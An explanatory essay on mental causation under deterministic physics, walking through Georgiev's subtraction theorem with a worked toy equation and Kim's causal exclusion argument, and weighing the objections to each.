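# Mental causation under deterministic physics: does a brain governed by fixed laws leave consciousness anything to do?

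## The background: deterministic laws, conscious states and ways of relating them

Mental causation is the influence of mental states on behaviour and, through behaviour, on the rest of the physical world. People rely on it every day. For example, a cook picks up a pan with an unexpectedly hot handle. The heat damages the skin, the cook feels pain, and the hand lets go. If asked why, the cook will say "because it hurt".

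A physiologist can describe the same few seconds without mentioning the pain. Heat excites nerve endings in the skin, electrical signals travel up the spinal cord to the cortex (the brain's outer layer), the motor area of the cortex sends signals back down, and the muscles move. Each step is a physical event that follows from earlier ones. If that description includes every cause, it is hard to see what the pain contributed.

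A hand that touches a hot stove can pull away before the pain arrives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), so the pain cannot have caused that withdrawal. This shows only that a hand can withdraw without the help of pain. Slower cases matter more. If a cook is holding a handle that warms over several seconds, the pain builds before the hand lets go, so the pain could have caused the movement. It could also have caused what the cook does next, such as running the hand under cold water or saying "that hurt".

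Philosophers care about the answer partly because other things, such as moral responsibility, seem to depend on it. If pains, wishes and decisions never moved anyone's body, a person would be "scarcely more than a passive observer" of it (*Mental Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), and it would make little sense to hold people responsible for what their bodies do.

### Deterministic laws

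Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of a system and its surroundings at one time, fix the system's state at every other time. The state is a list of the values of all the relevant physical quantities, and the laws give the rate at which each quantity changes in that state. To calculate a future state, one starts from a known complete state, called the initial conditions, uses the laws to work out the state a moment later, and repeats.

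Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, illustrates this with a small invented system of three quantities:

dx₁/dt = x₂  
dx₂/dt = x₃  
dx₃/dt = −x₃ − 4x₂ + 5x₁ − x₁³

Suppose the three start at 1, 2 and 3. Their rates of change are then 2, 3 and −7 (that is, −3 − 8 + 5 − 1). After a hundredth of a unit of time they are at about 1.02, 2.03 and 2.93, which give new rates, and so on. Georgiev ran the system on a computer four times from this start, for 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of time. Each run began with the same curve, because these equations have exactly one solution for each starting state. A brain has vastly more quantities, but if its laws are of this kind, one starting state still leads to one future, in which the hand does one thing.

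The definition includes the surroundings because the stove and other things outside the cook's head can affect what happens in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors because a bright star catches her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix what she would do, since the starlight was still outside it. If nothing travels faster than light, fixing what happens to the cook over the next second requires the state of everything within about 300,000 kilometres.

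Determinism does not imply predictability, though people often confuse the two. Georgiev's small system is chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring its starting state would soon ruin a forecast, even though its path is fixed. Determinism also differs from fate. A fated event would happen whatever anyone did, but under determinism a cooler handle would have led to a different future.

The definition of determinism also doesn't specify causes. It relates one whole state to another without identifying which part of the earlier state made the hand move. In most deterministic theories the later state also fixes the earlier one, yet nobody concludes that letting go of the pan caused the burn. So "the laws and the initial conditions fix what the hand does" does not imply "the pain did not cause the movement" without a further premise.

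It is still an open question whether the actual world is deterministic. Quantum mechanics is deterministic on the many-worlds interpretation and in David Bohm's version, but not on interpretations in which measurement makes the quantum state "collapse" to one outcome at random.

### Feelings, beliefs and intentions

When the handle burns, the cook feels something, believes that the handle is hot, and intends to put the pan down, all at the same time. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt part, or what it is like to have an experience. Philosophers call its qualities qualia, such as the sting of the burn or the difference between seeing turquoise and seeing dull brown. It is difficult to deny that qualia exist in this broad sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, use the word only for qualities that are non-physical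 and impossible to describe. Someone who rejects qualia in that narrow sense can still accept that burns hurt.

Beliefs and intentions are states about something, and many of them seem to have no particular feel. But the boundary between these states and felt experiences is not sharp. Galen Strawson holds that understanding a sentence is an experience in its own right, and anger that a burglar has been in the house seems to be both a feeling and a judgement.

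The distinction matters because an argument about one kind of state may not apply to the other. A belief is plausibly whatever state does what a belief does, such as steering the hand away from things the cook takes to be hot. If so, a brain state that does this is the belief, and the belief therefore has effects. Feelings are harder to treat this way, since it seems possible to imagine a state that does everything pain does without hurting. A philosopher could therefore hold that the cook's intention has effects but the pain has none.

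Beliefs about pain involve both kinds of state. The cook believes "I am in pain" and says so. If the pain caused that belief, and the belief moved the cook's mouth, the pain indirectly had a physical effect. Anyone who denies that pain has any physical effects must therefore say either that pains do not cause beliefs about pain or that those beliefs have no physical effects.

### Supervenience, closure and the idle pain

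On most theories of mind, feelings depend on brains in at least a minimal way, which philosophers call supervenience. This means that there can be no difference in mental state without some difference in physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains the idea with a forged El Greco that matches the original molecule for molecule. The forgery must show the same arrangement of shapes and colours, so the arrangement supervenes on the molecules. The price does not, because the forgery will sell for less. If pain supervenes on the physical, then an exact physical duplicate of the cook, in an exact duplicate of the kitchen, feels the same pain. The physical state that suffices for the pain at that moment is its supervenience base. The base occurs at the same time as the pain, whereas the heat comes before the burn.

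Dualists and physicalists can both accept that the mental supervenes on the physical, but they disagree about how strong the connection is. A dualist may think that the laws of nature tie a given brain state to a given feeling, but holds that under different laws a physical duplicate of a person could have felt nothing. Philosophers call such a duplicate a zombie. A physicalist holds that zombies are impossible whatever the laws. Physicalism is the thesis that everything either is physical or supervenes on the physical in this stronger sense.

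Dualists reject physicalism about the mind. René Descartes held that the mind is a separate thing that takes up no space. Most philosophers no longer believe in souls, but some are still property dualists, who hold that the brain is a physical object with some nonphysical properties, especially felt qualities.

Causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, poses a problem for dualism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this thesis "completeness" and reserves "closure" for the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes. The difference matters because the weaker thesis leaves open that a pain might be an additional cause of something that already has a physical one. If the laws are probabilistic, closure becomes the thesis that physical events fix the chance of each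 physical event, so closure does not require determinism. A world could also be deterministic without closure, if non-physical minds acted on brains by strict laws of their own.

If closure and dualism are both true, the muscle movements that free the cook's hand have a sufficient physical cause, and the pain is not part of it. The pain is then either a redundant cause, which makes no difference to what happens, or not a cause at all. Epiphenomenalism, the second option, is the view that the brain causes conscious states but that they have no physical effects. Thomas Henry Huxley, its best-known Victorian defender, compared the mind to a locomotive's steam whistle, which is sounded by the engine but does nothing to drive it.

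A diagram shows how epiphenomenalists differ from interactionists such as Descartes, who held that a non-physical mind changes what happens in the brain. In the diagram, P₁ is the brain state that causes the pain, and P₂ is the motor command that follows.

- Epiphenomenalism: P₁ causes the pain, and P₁ also causes P₂. No arrow leaves the pain.
- Interactionism: P₁ causes the pain, and the pain causes P₂.

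In both diagrams the cook feels a pain and then lets go, so the cook cannot tell from the order of events which diagram is right.

Physicalists can reply that the pain is itself a physical event and has whatever effects that event has. This helps, but it may not be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* repeats an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a soprano sings a word at a high pitch and shatters glass. The singing broke the glass because of its pitch, and the word's meaning had nothing to do with it. Someone might accept that the cook's pain is a brain event that moved the hand, and still wonder whether its hurting helped cause the movement, as the pitch helped break the glass, or was irrelevant, like the meaning.

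### The main theories

Theories of how mind and brain relate differ first over what the pain is, and their options for explaining its effects follow from that.

The identity theory and functionalism give different accounts of what pain is. Suppose that in humans bodily injury causes a certain kind of neural activity, say the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres, which in turn causes wincing, worry and the desire for relief. An identity theorist concludes that pain is C-fibre firing. For a functionalist, pain is the state with that pattern of causes and effects, and C-fibre firing is its realizer in humans, meaning the physical state that fills the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) mentions imaginary silicon-based Martians. If some silicon state played the same role in them, they too could be in pain. That possibility is a main reason many physicalists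 stopped identifying pain with any one physical property and became non-reductive physicalists.

Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, starts from the point that physics describes mass by what it does, such as how it affects an object's acceleration under a force, and leaves open what mass is in itself. Russellian monists hold that something must underlie this behaviour, and that consciousness either is that something or is built from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* distinguishes those who think the underlying properties are simple experiences from those who think they are only ingredients of experience.

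| Theory | What the cook's pain is | How the pain could move the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Neural activity under another description | In the way the neural activity does, since they are the same thing |
| Functionalism | A state with a certain causal role, which neural activity fills in humans | Through its realizer, though the realizer may deserve all the credit |
| Non-reductive physicalism | A property that depends wholly on neural activity without being identical to it | As a cause alongside its neural base, if one effect can have both |
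| Production view | Something distinct from the brain that the brain gives rise to | Not at all, if physical laws that leave it out fix what the brain does |
| Interactionism | A non-physical state, or a state of a non-physical mind | By changing what the neurons do, in which case closure is false |
| Russellian monism | The inner nature of what physics describes, or something built from it | As what underlies the physical properties that move the hand |

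Georgiev's terms can be misleading. He uses "functionalism" for the production view, which holds that the brain Φ produces a distinct mind Ψ (Φ → Ψ, Φ ≠ Ψ). A functionalist in the usual sense need not accept that pain is a separate product of the brain, so an argument against the production view is not necessarily an argument against functionalism. He uses "reductionism" for the view that Φ = Ψ, which is closer to the identity theory. Epiphenomenalism has no row in the table because it concerns what pain does and leaves open most of what pain is. If closure holds, the production view leads to epiphenomenalism.

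### Causing and being free

Discussions of determinism often shift from mental causation to free will. Free will seems to depend on mental causation, since it is hard to see how anyone could act freely if decisions never affected behaviour. The dependence does not run the other way, because a state can be a cause even if the past and the laws made it inevitable.

Georgiev separates the question of mental causation from that of free will in one of his theorems. He supposes that the mind is identical to the brain and that the brain's laws are deterministic. The mind then affects the physical world, because its present state helps determine the brain's later state. He argues that it still has no free will because it cannot choose how it will develop. Compatibilists, who think that freedom and determinism can both be real, would reject the last step, but the pain's effect on the hand does not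 depend on that dispute.

A state can be unavoidable and still have effects. When a cook burns a palm on a hot pan and lets go, the blister and the letting go are, under determinism, equally unavoidable given the past, but the heat still causes the blister. Any threat to the pain's causal role must therefore come from some difference between pain and heat. The most obvious difference is that heat appears in the equations of physics and pain does not.

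## The subtraction argument: running the brain with and without consciousness

One way to find out what something does is to remove it and see what changes. In 2023 Georgiev applied this test to consciousness and presented the result as a theorem. He argues that if a brain with conscious experiences behaves exactly like the same brain without them, the experiences do nothing.

Nobody can run this test on a living cook, because nobody knows how to remove the pain while leaving every neuron unchanged. Georgiev runs it on the equations instead.

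### The theorem and its proof

Georgiev writes Φ(t) for the state of the brain at time t, W(t) for the state of the surrounding world, and Ψ(t) for the conscious experience at that time. For the cook, Φ(t) is a long list of physical quantities, such as the voltages across neurons' membranes. W(t) covers the pan, the kitchen and the rest of the cook's body. Ψ(t) is what the cook is feeling.

He starts from two premises:

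- At each moment the brain produces the mind: Φ(0) → Ψ(0), Φ(t₁) → Ψ(t₁), Φ(t₂) → Ψ(t₂), and so on.
- Ordinary differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity is changing, govern Φ(t) and W(t). Only physical quantities of the brain and the world appear in them.

The equations need not be split into one set for the brain and another for the world. The handle's temperature affects the nerves, and the nerves affect where the handle goes, so the handle and the nerves have to be calculated together.

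The proof has four steps:

1. Take the starting states Φ(0) and W(0). Because the equations are deterministic, these states fix Φ(t) and W(t) at every later time.
2. Working out Φ(t) and W(t) never requires a value for Ψ, because Ψ is not one of the quantities in the equations.
3. Compare two cases with the same starting states and the same equations. In case 1 the brain produces the experiences Ψ(0), Ψ(t₁), Ψ(t₂) and so on. In case 2 it produces none. The calculation is the same in both cases, so subtracting one result from the other leaves nothing:

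   Φ_case 1(t) − Φ_case 2(t) = 0  
   W_case 1(t) − W_case 2(t) = 0

4. The effect of the experiences is whatever the subtraction leaves over. It leaves zero, so the experiences affect neither the brain nor the world.

The zero for W applies to speech as well as movement. In case 2 the cook feels no pain, but lets go at the same instant as in case 1, runs the hand under the cold tap for just as long, and says "that hurt" in the same tone of voice.

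### A calculation with a label on it

Georgiev's small invented system makes the second step easier to see. Written as a single equation, it is

x‴ = −x″ − 4x′ + 5x − x³

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, x″ is the rate at which x′ changes, and x‴ is the rate at which x″ changes. This is the same system as the one with x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are now written as x, x′ and x″. At Georgiev's starting values of 1, 2 and 3, x‴ is −7.

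Over a step of 0.1 units of time, x rises by 0.1 × 2, x′ rises by 0.1 × 3, and x″ falls by 0.1 × 7. The new values are 1.2, 2.3 and 2.3. The step is rather long, so these are approximate. The exact solution at that moment is about 1.214, 2.265 and 2.297, and shorter steps would come closer to it. The next step uses the new values in the same way:

x‴ = −2.3 − (4 × 2.3) + (5 × 1.2) − 1.2³ = −7.228

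Suppose someone does the whole calculation twice, on two sheets of paper, and writes "conscious" beside every line of one and "not conscious" beside every line of the other.

| Time | x | x′ | x″ | x‴ | Label, sheet 1 | Label, sheet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −7 | conscious | not conscious |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −7.228 | conscious | not conscious |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 2.53 | 1.577 | −7.471 | conscious | not conscious |

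Each row of numbers is calculated from the row above. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so the two sheets contain the same numbers, and changing the labels would not alter them.

Georgiev supposes that the brain produces the experience, so labels generated by a rule match his view better than labels someone simply writes in. The rule might be to write "conscious" whenever x″ is above 2 and "not conscious" otherwise, which gives "conscious", "conscious", "not conscious". The numbers now determine the labels, as the brain is supposed to determine the experience, but the labels still don't affect the numbers, which would be the same without the rule.

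The label matters if we add a term L to the right-hand side of the equation, with L equal to 1 on the "conscious" sheet and 0 on the other. From the same start, x‴ is now −6 on one sheet and −7 on the other. The sheets then differ in x″ at time 0.1 (2.4 and 2.3), in x′ at time 0.2 (2.54 and 2.53), and in x at time 0.3 (1.684 and 1.683). The equation is still deterministic, but the subtraction no longer gives zero.

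So determinism alone does not mean that consciousness has no effect. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) make the same point in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, which uses a similar comparison to ask whether computers could be conscious. They write that their result is compatible with consciousness affecting a system in a fully deterministic way.

### Experiences that take time

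Feeling a burn may depend on more than the brain's state at an instant. Many scientific theories tie an experience to a brain process that takes time, such as passing a signal back and forth between areas.

Georgiev adjusts the proof to allow for this. Instead of a single state producing an experience, a stretch of brain activity produces it:

[Φ(t₀) ~ Φ(t₁)] → Ψ(0), [Φ(t₁) ~ Φ(t₂)] → Ψ(t₁), and so on

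The sign ~ stands for the one path the equations allow between the two states. In the table, this amounts to a rule that uses two rows at once. Between times 0 and 0.1, x″ fell by 0.7, and between 0.1 and 0.2 it fell by about 0.723. A rule such as "write 'conscious' if x″ fell by more than 0.71 during the step" would label only the second step. This rule is more complicated than the earlier one, but the person doing the arithmetic can still ignore it. The rest of the proof is unchanged, because Georgiev solves the equations without using the premise about production.

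The adjustment works against someone who thinks a stretch of brain activity produces an experience distinct from itself, but not against someone who thinks the experience is that activity. On the second view, case 2 would have to both contain the activity and lack it.

### The version with Hamilton's equations

The toy system is only an illustration, and no brain obeys it. Georgiev (2025), in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, restates the proof for classical mechanics, the physics that came before quantum theory, using the equations that William Rowan Hamilton devised in the nineteenth century. They describe a system of n particles by 3n positions, written qᵢ, and 3n momenta, written pᵢ (a particle's momentum is normally its mass times its velocity). The total energy H, expressed in terms of the positions and momenta, then determines how all of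 them change:

dqᵢ/dt = ∂H/∂pᵢ  
dpᵢ/dt = −∂H/∂qᵢ

Under the first equation, each position changes at a rate equal to how steeply the energy rises as the matching momentum increases. Under the second, each momentum changes at a rate equal to how steeply the energy falls as the matching position increases.

A weight on a spring is the standard simple case. If its mass and the stiffness of the spring are both 1, its energy is H = p²/2 + q²/2, and Hamilton's equations become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. If the weight starts at rest at q = 1, its momentum initially changes at a rate of −1 as the spring pulls it back. Georgiev's toy system can't take this form, because it has three quantities and Hamilton's equations pair each position with a momentum.

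The same argument applies to a brain made of classical particles, though the list of positions and momenta would be enormous. Georgiev starts from what he calls an insentient brain state, leaving out the surroundings for simplicity. He then compares a case in which that state and Hamilton's equations give rise to experiences with a case in which they don't. The positions and momenta are the same in both cases, so subtracting one set from the other again gives zero.

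He also supposes that a water molecule in the brain moves through three places, 1 → 2 → 3, and that this movement helps to produce an experience. Under Hamilton's equations, the molecule would move in the same way if it produced no experience. An observer therefore could not tell from the movement whether it had produced one.

This version covers every classical system, not just the toy equation. But it depends largely on the word "insentient". By describing the starting state that way, Georgiev already assumes that the positions and momenta of the particles in the cook's head do not add up to a feeling. Someone who thinks they do would object to that description before any equation appears.

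### Four assumptions in the proof

Georgiev says that his theorem rests on two premises, but it's easier to see where people disagree with him if they are split into four assumptions:

- Determinism: the equations and the starting state allow only one future for the brain and the world.
- Distinctness: the experience Ψ is something other than the brain activity Φ that produces it.
- Absence: Ψ is not in the equations, and nothing that is in them depends on Ψ.
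- Removability: case 2 is possible, so that the same starting state and the same equations could occur without the experience.

Determinism allows Georgiev to treat the two cases as one calculation. According to him, if the equations include chance, two runs from the same start will almost always differ, so the subtraction will not give zero. Even without chance, ordinary differential equations need extra conditions to guarantee a single future. For instance, if x′ = 2√x and x starts at 0, x can either stay at 0 forever or grow as t². The toy equation does not have this problem.

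To assume that consciousness is absent from physics is to assume more than that it doesn't appear in the equations, because a quantity can be missing from a theory's equations and still affect what they describe. Kleiner and Ludwig give the example of a charged capacitor draining through a resistor. The voltage at time t is V(t) = V₀e^(−t/RC), where R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. Temperature doesn't appear in this formula, but R depends on it. If R is 1,000 ohms, RC is one second and the capacitor starts at 10 volts, the voltage after one second is about 3.7 volts. If warming the resistor raises R to 1,100 ohms, the voltage after one second is about 4.0 volts. The colour of the resistor's coating is also missing from the formula, but it makes no difference to the voltage.

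For Georgiev's argument to work, the equations must contain neither a symbol for pain nor any quantity that would take a different value if the pain were missing, as R does when the resistor is cooler. He rules out such a quantity by assuming that the equations are already complete and that physical quantities fix everything in them. This amounts to assuming causal closure for the brain and its surroundings, and the theorem does not support that assumption.

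Georgiev does not list removability among his premises, and it fits awkwardly with one he does list, that a brain in the state Φ(t₁) produces the experience Ψ(t₁). In case 2 the brain is in exactly that state but produces no experience. The brain still follows the usual equations, but the link between brains and experiences has failed. Whether this is possible is a large question in itself.

Ordinary losses of consciousness can't provide this comparison, because they also change the brain physically. Georgiev mentions concussion, a sudden drop in blood sugar and general anaesthesia as circumstances in which a brain stops producing experiences. If the cook were anaesthetised, the hand on the hot handle would behave very differently, but that wouldn't show that the pain had moved the hand, since the drug acts on the neurons and changes much else. A fair comparison has to keep the whole physical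 state the same, and no experiment can do that while removing the experience.

The last step of Georgiev's proof assumes that the effect of something is the difference that removing it makes. That usually works, but not always. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it alone, the window still breaks when one stone is taken away, so the subtraction gives zero for each of them. Yet it would be odd to conclude that neither stone broke the window. A philosopher who thinks that the neural activity and the pain both cause the hand to let go could therefore accept the zero and still reject Georgiev's conclusion, but would then have to explain why the cook's letting go should have two sufficient causes every time.

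### What Georgiev means by functionalism

Georgiev calls his result a theorem about "classical functionalism", by which he means the production view. He treats "gives rise to", "generates" and "creates" as synonyms for "produces", and he takes the claim that the mind emerges from the brain to be the same view. His 2025 paper describes functionalism differently, as the view that conscious experiences are missing from the physical equations but can be switched on and off.

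The proof therefore assumes distinctness and absence from the start, as part of Georgiev's definition of a functionalist. There is nothing wrong with proving a theorem about a view defined this way, but the theorem does not apply to functionalists in the usual sense.

Georgiev (2023) argues that feelings are absent from the equations of classical physics. Classical physics, as he describes it, assumes that instruments can measure every physical quantity. No instrument can measure what a burn feels like, so the feeling can't be one of the quantities in the equations. This might show that physicists have no separate symbol for pain, but it doesn't show that pain is anything beyond what their existing symbols describe.

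The toy equation illustrates the difference. The word "rising" does not appear in it, but x is rising whenever x′ is greater than 0. Nobody could remove the fact that x is rising without changing the numbers in the table. The rising is also relevant to where x goes next, since x′ determines that.

Functionalists in the usual sense, who define a pain by its causes and effects, think of mental states in roughly this way. The plainest example is the early version Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls machine state functionalism. Putnam compared a mind to a computing machine whose instructions all have the same form: if the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ. An instruction for the cook might be that if the system is in pain and is holding a handle, it opens its hand and goes into a state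 of relief. Pain is part of the instruction, and if it were deleted, the machine would have no rule for what to do with the handle.

A functionalist of this kind rejects absence, because pain helps determine what happens next. Some functionalists hold that the cook's pain is whatever neural activity fills the role of pain, and so deny that the two are distinct. Others hold that pain is the property of having some state or other that fills the role. That property isn't the same thing as C-fibre firing, since a silicon state could fill the role in a Martian, but it isn't a separate product of the firing either. If the firing fills the role, the cook is in pain, and the brain doesn't have to produce anything further. Both groups therefore reject the form of distinctness that Georgiev needs, in which Φ could exist without Ψ.

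This doesn't settle whether functionalism is right. A critic can still ask what the causal role contributes if the neurons' firing is enough to open the hand, or doubt that any causal role could capture the way a burn hurts. But these are separate objections, and the subtraction argument doesn't establish either.

### Comparing two theories

What the subtraction gives depends on what the person doing it leaves out. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, make this explicit by comparing theories, where Georgiev compares two runs of the same equations. They start with a theory T that doesn't mention consciousness, such as a theory of how neurons behave. They then take a theory of consciousness M, which covers the same physical states and adds experiences. Consciousness is "dynamically relevant" according to M if a conscious system develops differently under M from the way T alone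 would have it develop. Their 2023 paper puts this in symbols:

S is conscious in k_M ⇒ k_M|T ≠ k_T

Here k_T is the path that system S follows according to T, k_M is its path according to M, and k_M|T is the physical part of k_M.

They give the example of a car. A theory of how a car responds to its pedals and steering wheel leaves out the contents of the boot and the colour of the seats. Adding a heavy box in the boot to the theory changes the predicted path, perhaps to one on which the car tips over in a sharp turn, but adding the colour of the seats does not. In Georgiev's theorem, consciousness is like the seat colour. His M consists of T's equations plus a rule for which experiences go with which brain states, so k_M|T and k_T must be equal.

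But if consciousness is a job that part of the brain does, T has to leave that job out, and the result changes. In the toy equation, suppose the term −4x′ represents the job. Without it, x‴ starts at −3 + 5 − 1 = 1 instead of −7, and after a step of 0.1, x″ is 3.1 instead of 2.3. Kleiner and Ludwig mention a simple theory of this kind, on which consciousness is a cognitive function that unconscious systems lack. Global neuronal workspace theory, a well-known example from neuroscience, links consciousness to a network of neurons with long connections that exchange signals between distant areas of the brain. A brain without that network would process information differently.

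Georgiev would probably reply that this comparison removes the neurons' work along with the feeling, when only the feeling was in question. A functionalist would answer that the two can't be separated. They disagree about whether the feeling can be removed on its own, and no calculation will decide that.

Integrated information theory is a real example of the production view. In this scientific theory, how conscious a system is, and in what way, depends on how its parts affect one another. Kleiner and Ludwig point out that its mathematics takes a physical description of a system as input and gives a description of its experience as output. The output never feeds back into the physical description, so the system behaves as it would without the theory. The experiences are like the labels in the table, although the rule for assigning them is much more elaborate.

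Kleiner and Ludwig regard this as a fault in the mathematics, not a discovery about consciousness, because the theory starts from the philosophical premise that experience is what fundamentally exists. They also give a general reason to expect consciousness to make a difference. Experiments on consciousness often ask people to press a button when they see something. If the button presses do not depend on what people experience, it is hard to see how the results could support one theory of consciousness over another. They admit that this argument is not a proof.

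### What Georgiev concludes

Georgiev takes the theorem as an "indicator" that at least one of his premises is false in the actual world, not as proof that consciousness does nothing. His reason is that human consciousness evolved by natural selection, which he thinks would have been impossible if consciousness had no effects. In *Evolution of Consciousness* (2023), he limits the problem to theories in which consciousness emerges from the brain and classical physics governs the brain. The proof no longer applies to a theory that drops either claim.

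He is impatient with philosophers, including Jaegwon Kim, who state the problem as a list of separate claims and then look for the one to reject. He says the theory of differential equations can't be divided that way, because anyone who accepts the equations must also accept that they have solutions and that each starting state leads to only one.

This is fair as far as the mathematics goes, at least for well-behaved equations. But the mathematics does not establish distinctness, absence or removability. A person can accept everything in a textbook on differential equations and think that the cook's pain is a pattern of neural activity, or that it is something else and the true equations include a term for it, like the L in the modified toy equation. Georgiev himself separates the assumptions when he compares theories. One theory is deterministic but identifies the mind with the brain, and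 another keeps the mind distinct but adds chance to the equations.

He himself gives up all four assumptions. He identifies the mind with the state of the brain, so the equations already describe experience and there is nothing separate to switch off. He also replaces deterministic physics with a version of quantum mechanics that includes chance, mainly to make room for free will. If natural selection shows that consciousness has effects, then at least one of the assumptions is wrong, though giving up either absence or removability alone would be enough to avoid the conclusion. An epiphenomenalist can keep every assumption and accept the conclusion, but must then explain how natural selection could have left people with feelings that had no effects.

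## Kim's exclusion argument

Georgiev's subtraction leaves open the possibility that the cook's letting go has two causes, the neural activity and the pain. Non-reductive physicalists want to say this. Jaegwon Kim tried to show that they cannot. He developed the argument from a 1968 paper by Norman Malcolm, and set out its best-known versions in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005).

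Kim starts from an ordinary case in which a pain seems to cause something and counts the causes of that effect, rather than comparing a conscious brain with an unconscious one.

### Four states in a square

A moment after the burn, the cook's hand hurts, and because it hurts, the cook wants to hold it under the cold tap. One mental state, the pain (M), seems to have caused another, the desire (M\*). If mental states supervene on physical ones, the pain has a physical base, P, and the desire has a physical base, P\*. For now, P can be the firing of C-fibres, although the full base of a pain would have to include much more of the brain.

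The four states form a square, with the pain M at the top left, the desire M\* at the top right, and P and P\* directly below them. Time runs from left to right. The vertical links represent supervenience, so each lower state suffices for the one above it at the same moment. The horizontal links represent causation. Kim and his critics agree that P causes P\*, but disagree about whether the pain causes the desire.

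In the first stage of the argument, Kim points out that we can explain why the cook now wants cold water in two ways: the hand hurts, or the cook's brain is in state P\*, and anyone whose brain is in that state has the desire, whatever happened a moment earlier. Kim sees a tension between these explanations and resolves it by concluding that the pain brought about the desire by bringing about P\*. One general reason to accept this is that it is hard to see how anything could change a person's desires without changing that person's brain, just as nobody can rearrange the shapes in the forged El Greco without moving some paint.

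The square now has a diagonal link from M down to P\*. This link rules out the easy reply that pains cause only desires and beliefs, while neurons alone move the muscles. If a pain can affect a desire only by affecting the brain, then it has either physical effects or no effects at all.

Kim's critics doubt that there is any tension to resolve. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, who reconstruct the 2005 version in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, say the two answers do not even seem to compete. Block (2003) argues in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* that a non-reductive physicalist expects every state above the level of basic physics to have a cause at its own level and a base at a lower one. The exclusion principle does not help Kim here, since it concerns rival causes and P\* is not a cause of the desire. But Block does not dispute the diagonal link itself, and the letting go doesn't require it, because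 a hand opening is already a physical event.

In the second stage, Kim argues in two ways that P\* has a physical cause. The first uses supervenience: P suffices for the pain, and the pain is supposed to suffice for P\*, so there is as much reason to call P the cause of P\* as to call the pain its cause. The second uses closure: P\* is a physical event with a cause at the time of the pain, so it has a physical cause at that time. P\* then has both a mental and a physical cause, and on the non-reductive view they are distinct. The exclusion principle allows only one unless P\* is overdetermined, which Kim denies. Closure requires the physical cause, so the pain did not cause P\*, and by the first stage it did not cause the desire.

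Kim thinks it obvious that mental states such as pains have effects, and he takes the argument to show that non-reductive physicalists are wrong to distinguish mental properties from physical ones.

### The premises, stated exactly

Thomas Kroedel, in *The Exclusion Problem*, sets out the problem as five claims that cannot comfortably all be true:

- Distinctness: mental events are never identical to physical events.
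- Efficacy: some mental events have physical effects.
- Completeness: if a physical event has any cause, it has a physical cause. This is closure without the word "sufficient".
- Exclusion: only an overdetermined effect can have two or more causes at once.
- Non-overdetermination: overdetermination is not systematic among the things that mental events cause.

Suppose the cook's pain made the hand let go, as efficacy allows. By completeness, the letting go also had a physical cause, say the firing of C-fibres. By distinctness, the pain and the physical cause are two separate causes, so by exclusion the letting go was overdetermined. The same reasoning applies whenever a pain or a decision moves anyone, so all such movements are overdetermined, which contradicts non-overdetermination.

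The contradiction follows only if all five premises hold. An identity theorist rejects distinctness, which leaves one cause under two descriptions. An epiphenomenalist rejects efficacy, and an interactionist rejects completeness, so that the pain can be a cause without a physical cause alongside it. Someone who rejects exclusion can allow two causes without calling the effect overdetermined. Someone who rejects non-overdetermination accepts that human actions routinely have two independent causes.

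Kroedel admits that the five claims are not quite strictly inconsistent. Deriving a contradiction from them also requires assuming that the physical cause occurs at the same time as the mental one, and that mental causation is common. Kim's version of closure implies the first assumption, because it requires a physical cause at the same time as any other cause.

Supervenience is not among the five. Kim needs it only for the first stage, which extends the result from the opening of the hand to the desire for cold water. A dualist who rejects supervenience but accepts completeness therefore still faces the problem of how a mental event could cause the hand to open.

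Marras and Yli-Vakkuri find another premise in Kim's argument, which he does not state. Non-reductive physicalists say that being in pain is a different property from having firing C-fibres. Kim's argument also requires the cook's particular pain to be a different event from the particular firing. That doesn't follow from the difference in properties, because one event can have two properties, as a collision can be both loud and expensive. Without the extra premise, the argument supports the conclusion that the pain and the firing are one event, since they cause the same thing at the same time without overdetermining it. Donald Davidson had reached that view by a different argument in 1970, and many non-reductive physicalists already accept it.

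Kim can fill the gap with his own theory of events, on which an event is an object's having a property at a time, so two properties make two events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that this theory already contradicts the kind of non-reductive physicalism that Davidson held, so the argument no longer needs its claims about causes and closure. Kim reasonably suggests in a footnote that the argument could instead concern whether the event had its effect in virtue of being a pain. The soprano example raised the same question. Even if a single event in the cook's head moved the hand, a non-reductive physicalist still has to say whether its hurting mattered. But Marras and Yli-Vakkuri complain that Kim never spells out the restated argument.

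### How it differs from the subtraction argument

Kroedel separates two worries about the physical world leaving no room for the mind. The first, which is close to Georgiev's argument, is that the physical past and the physical laws already guarantee what happens, so nothing mental could have a part in it. A philosopher can answer this worry, at least in principle, by saying that mental causes always act together with physical ones. But then every action would have too many causes, which is the second worry and the one Kim raises.

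| | Subtraction argument | Exclusion argument |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Determinism, distinctness, absence and removability | Distinctness, closure, the exclusion principle and no systematic overdetermination (plus supervenience, for mental effects) |
| Shows, if the assumptions hold | Removing the experience would change nothing in the brain or its surroundings | A mental state that is distinct from every physical state is not a cause |
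| Against whom | The production view | Non-reductive physicalism, and any dualist who accepts closure |

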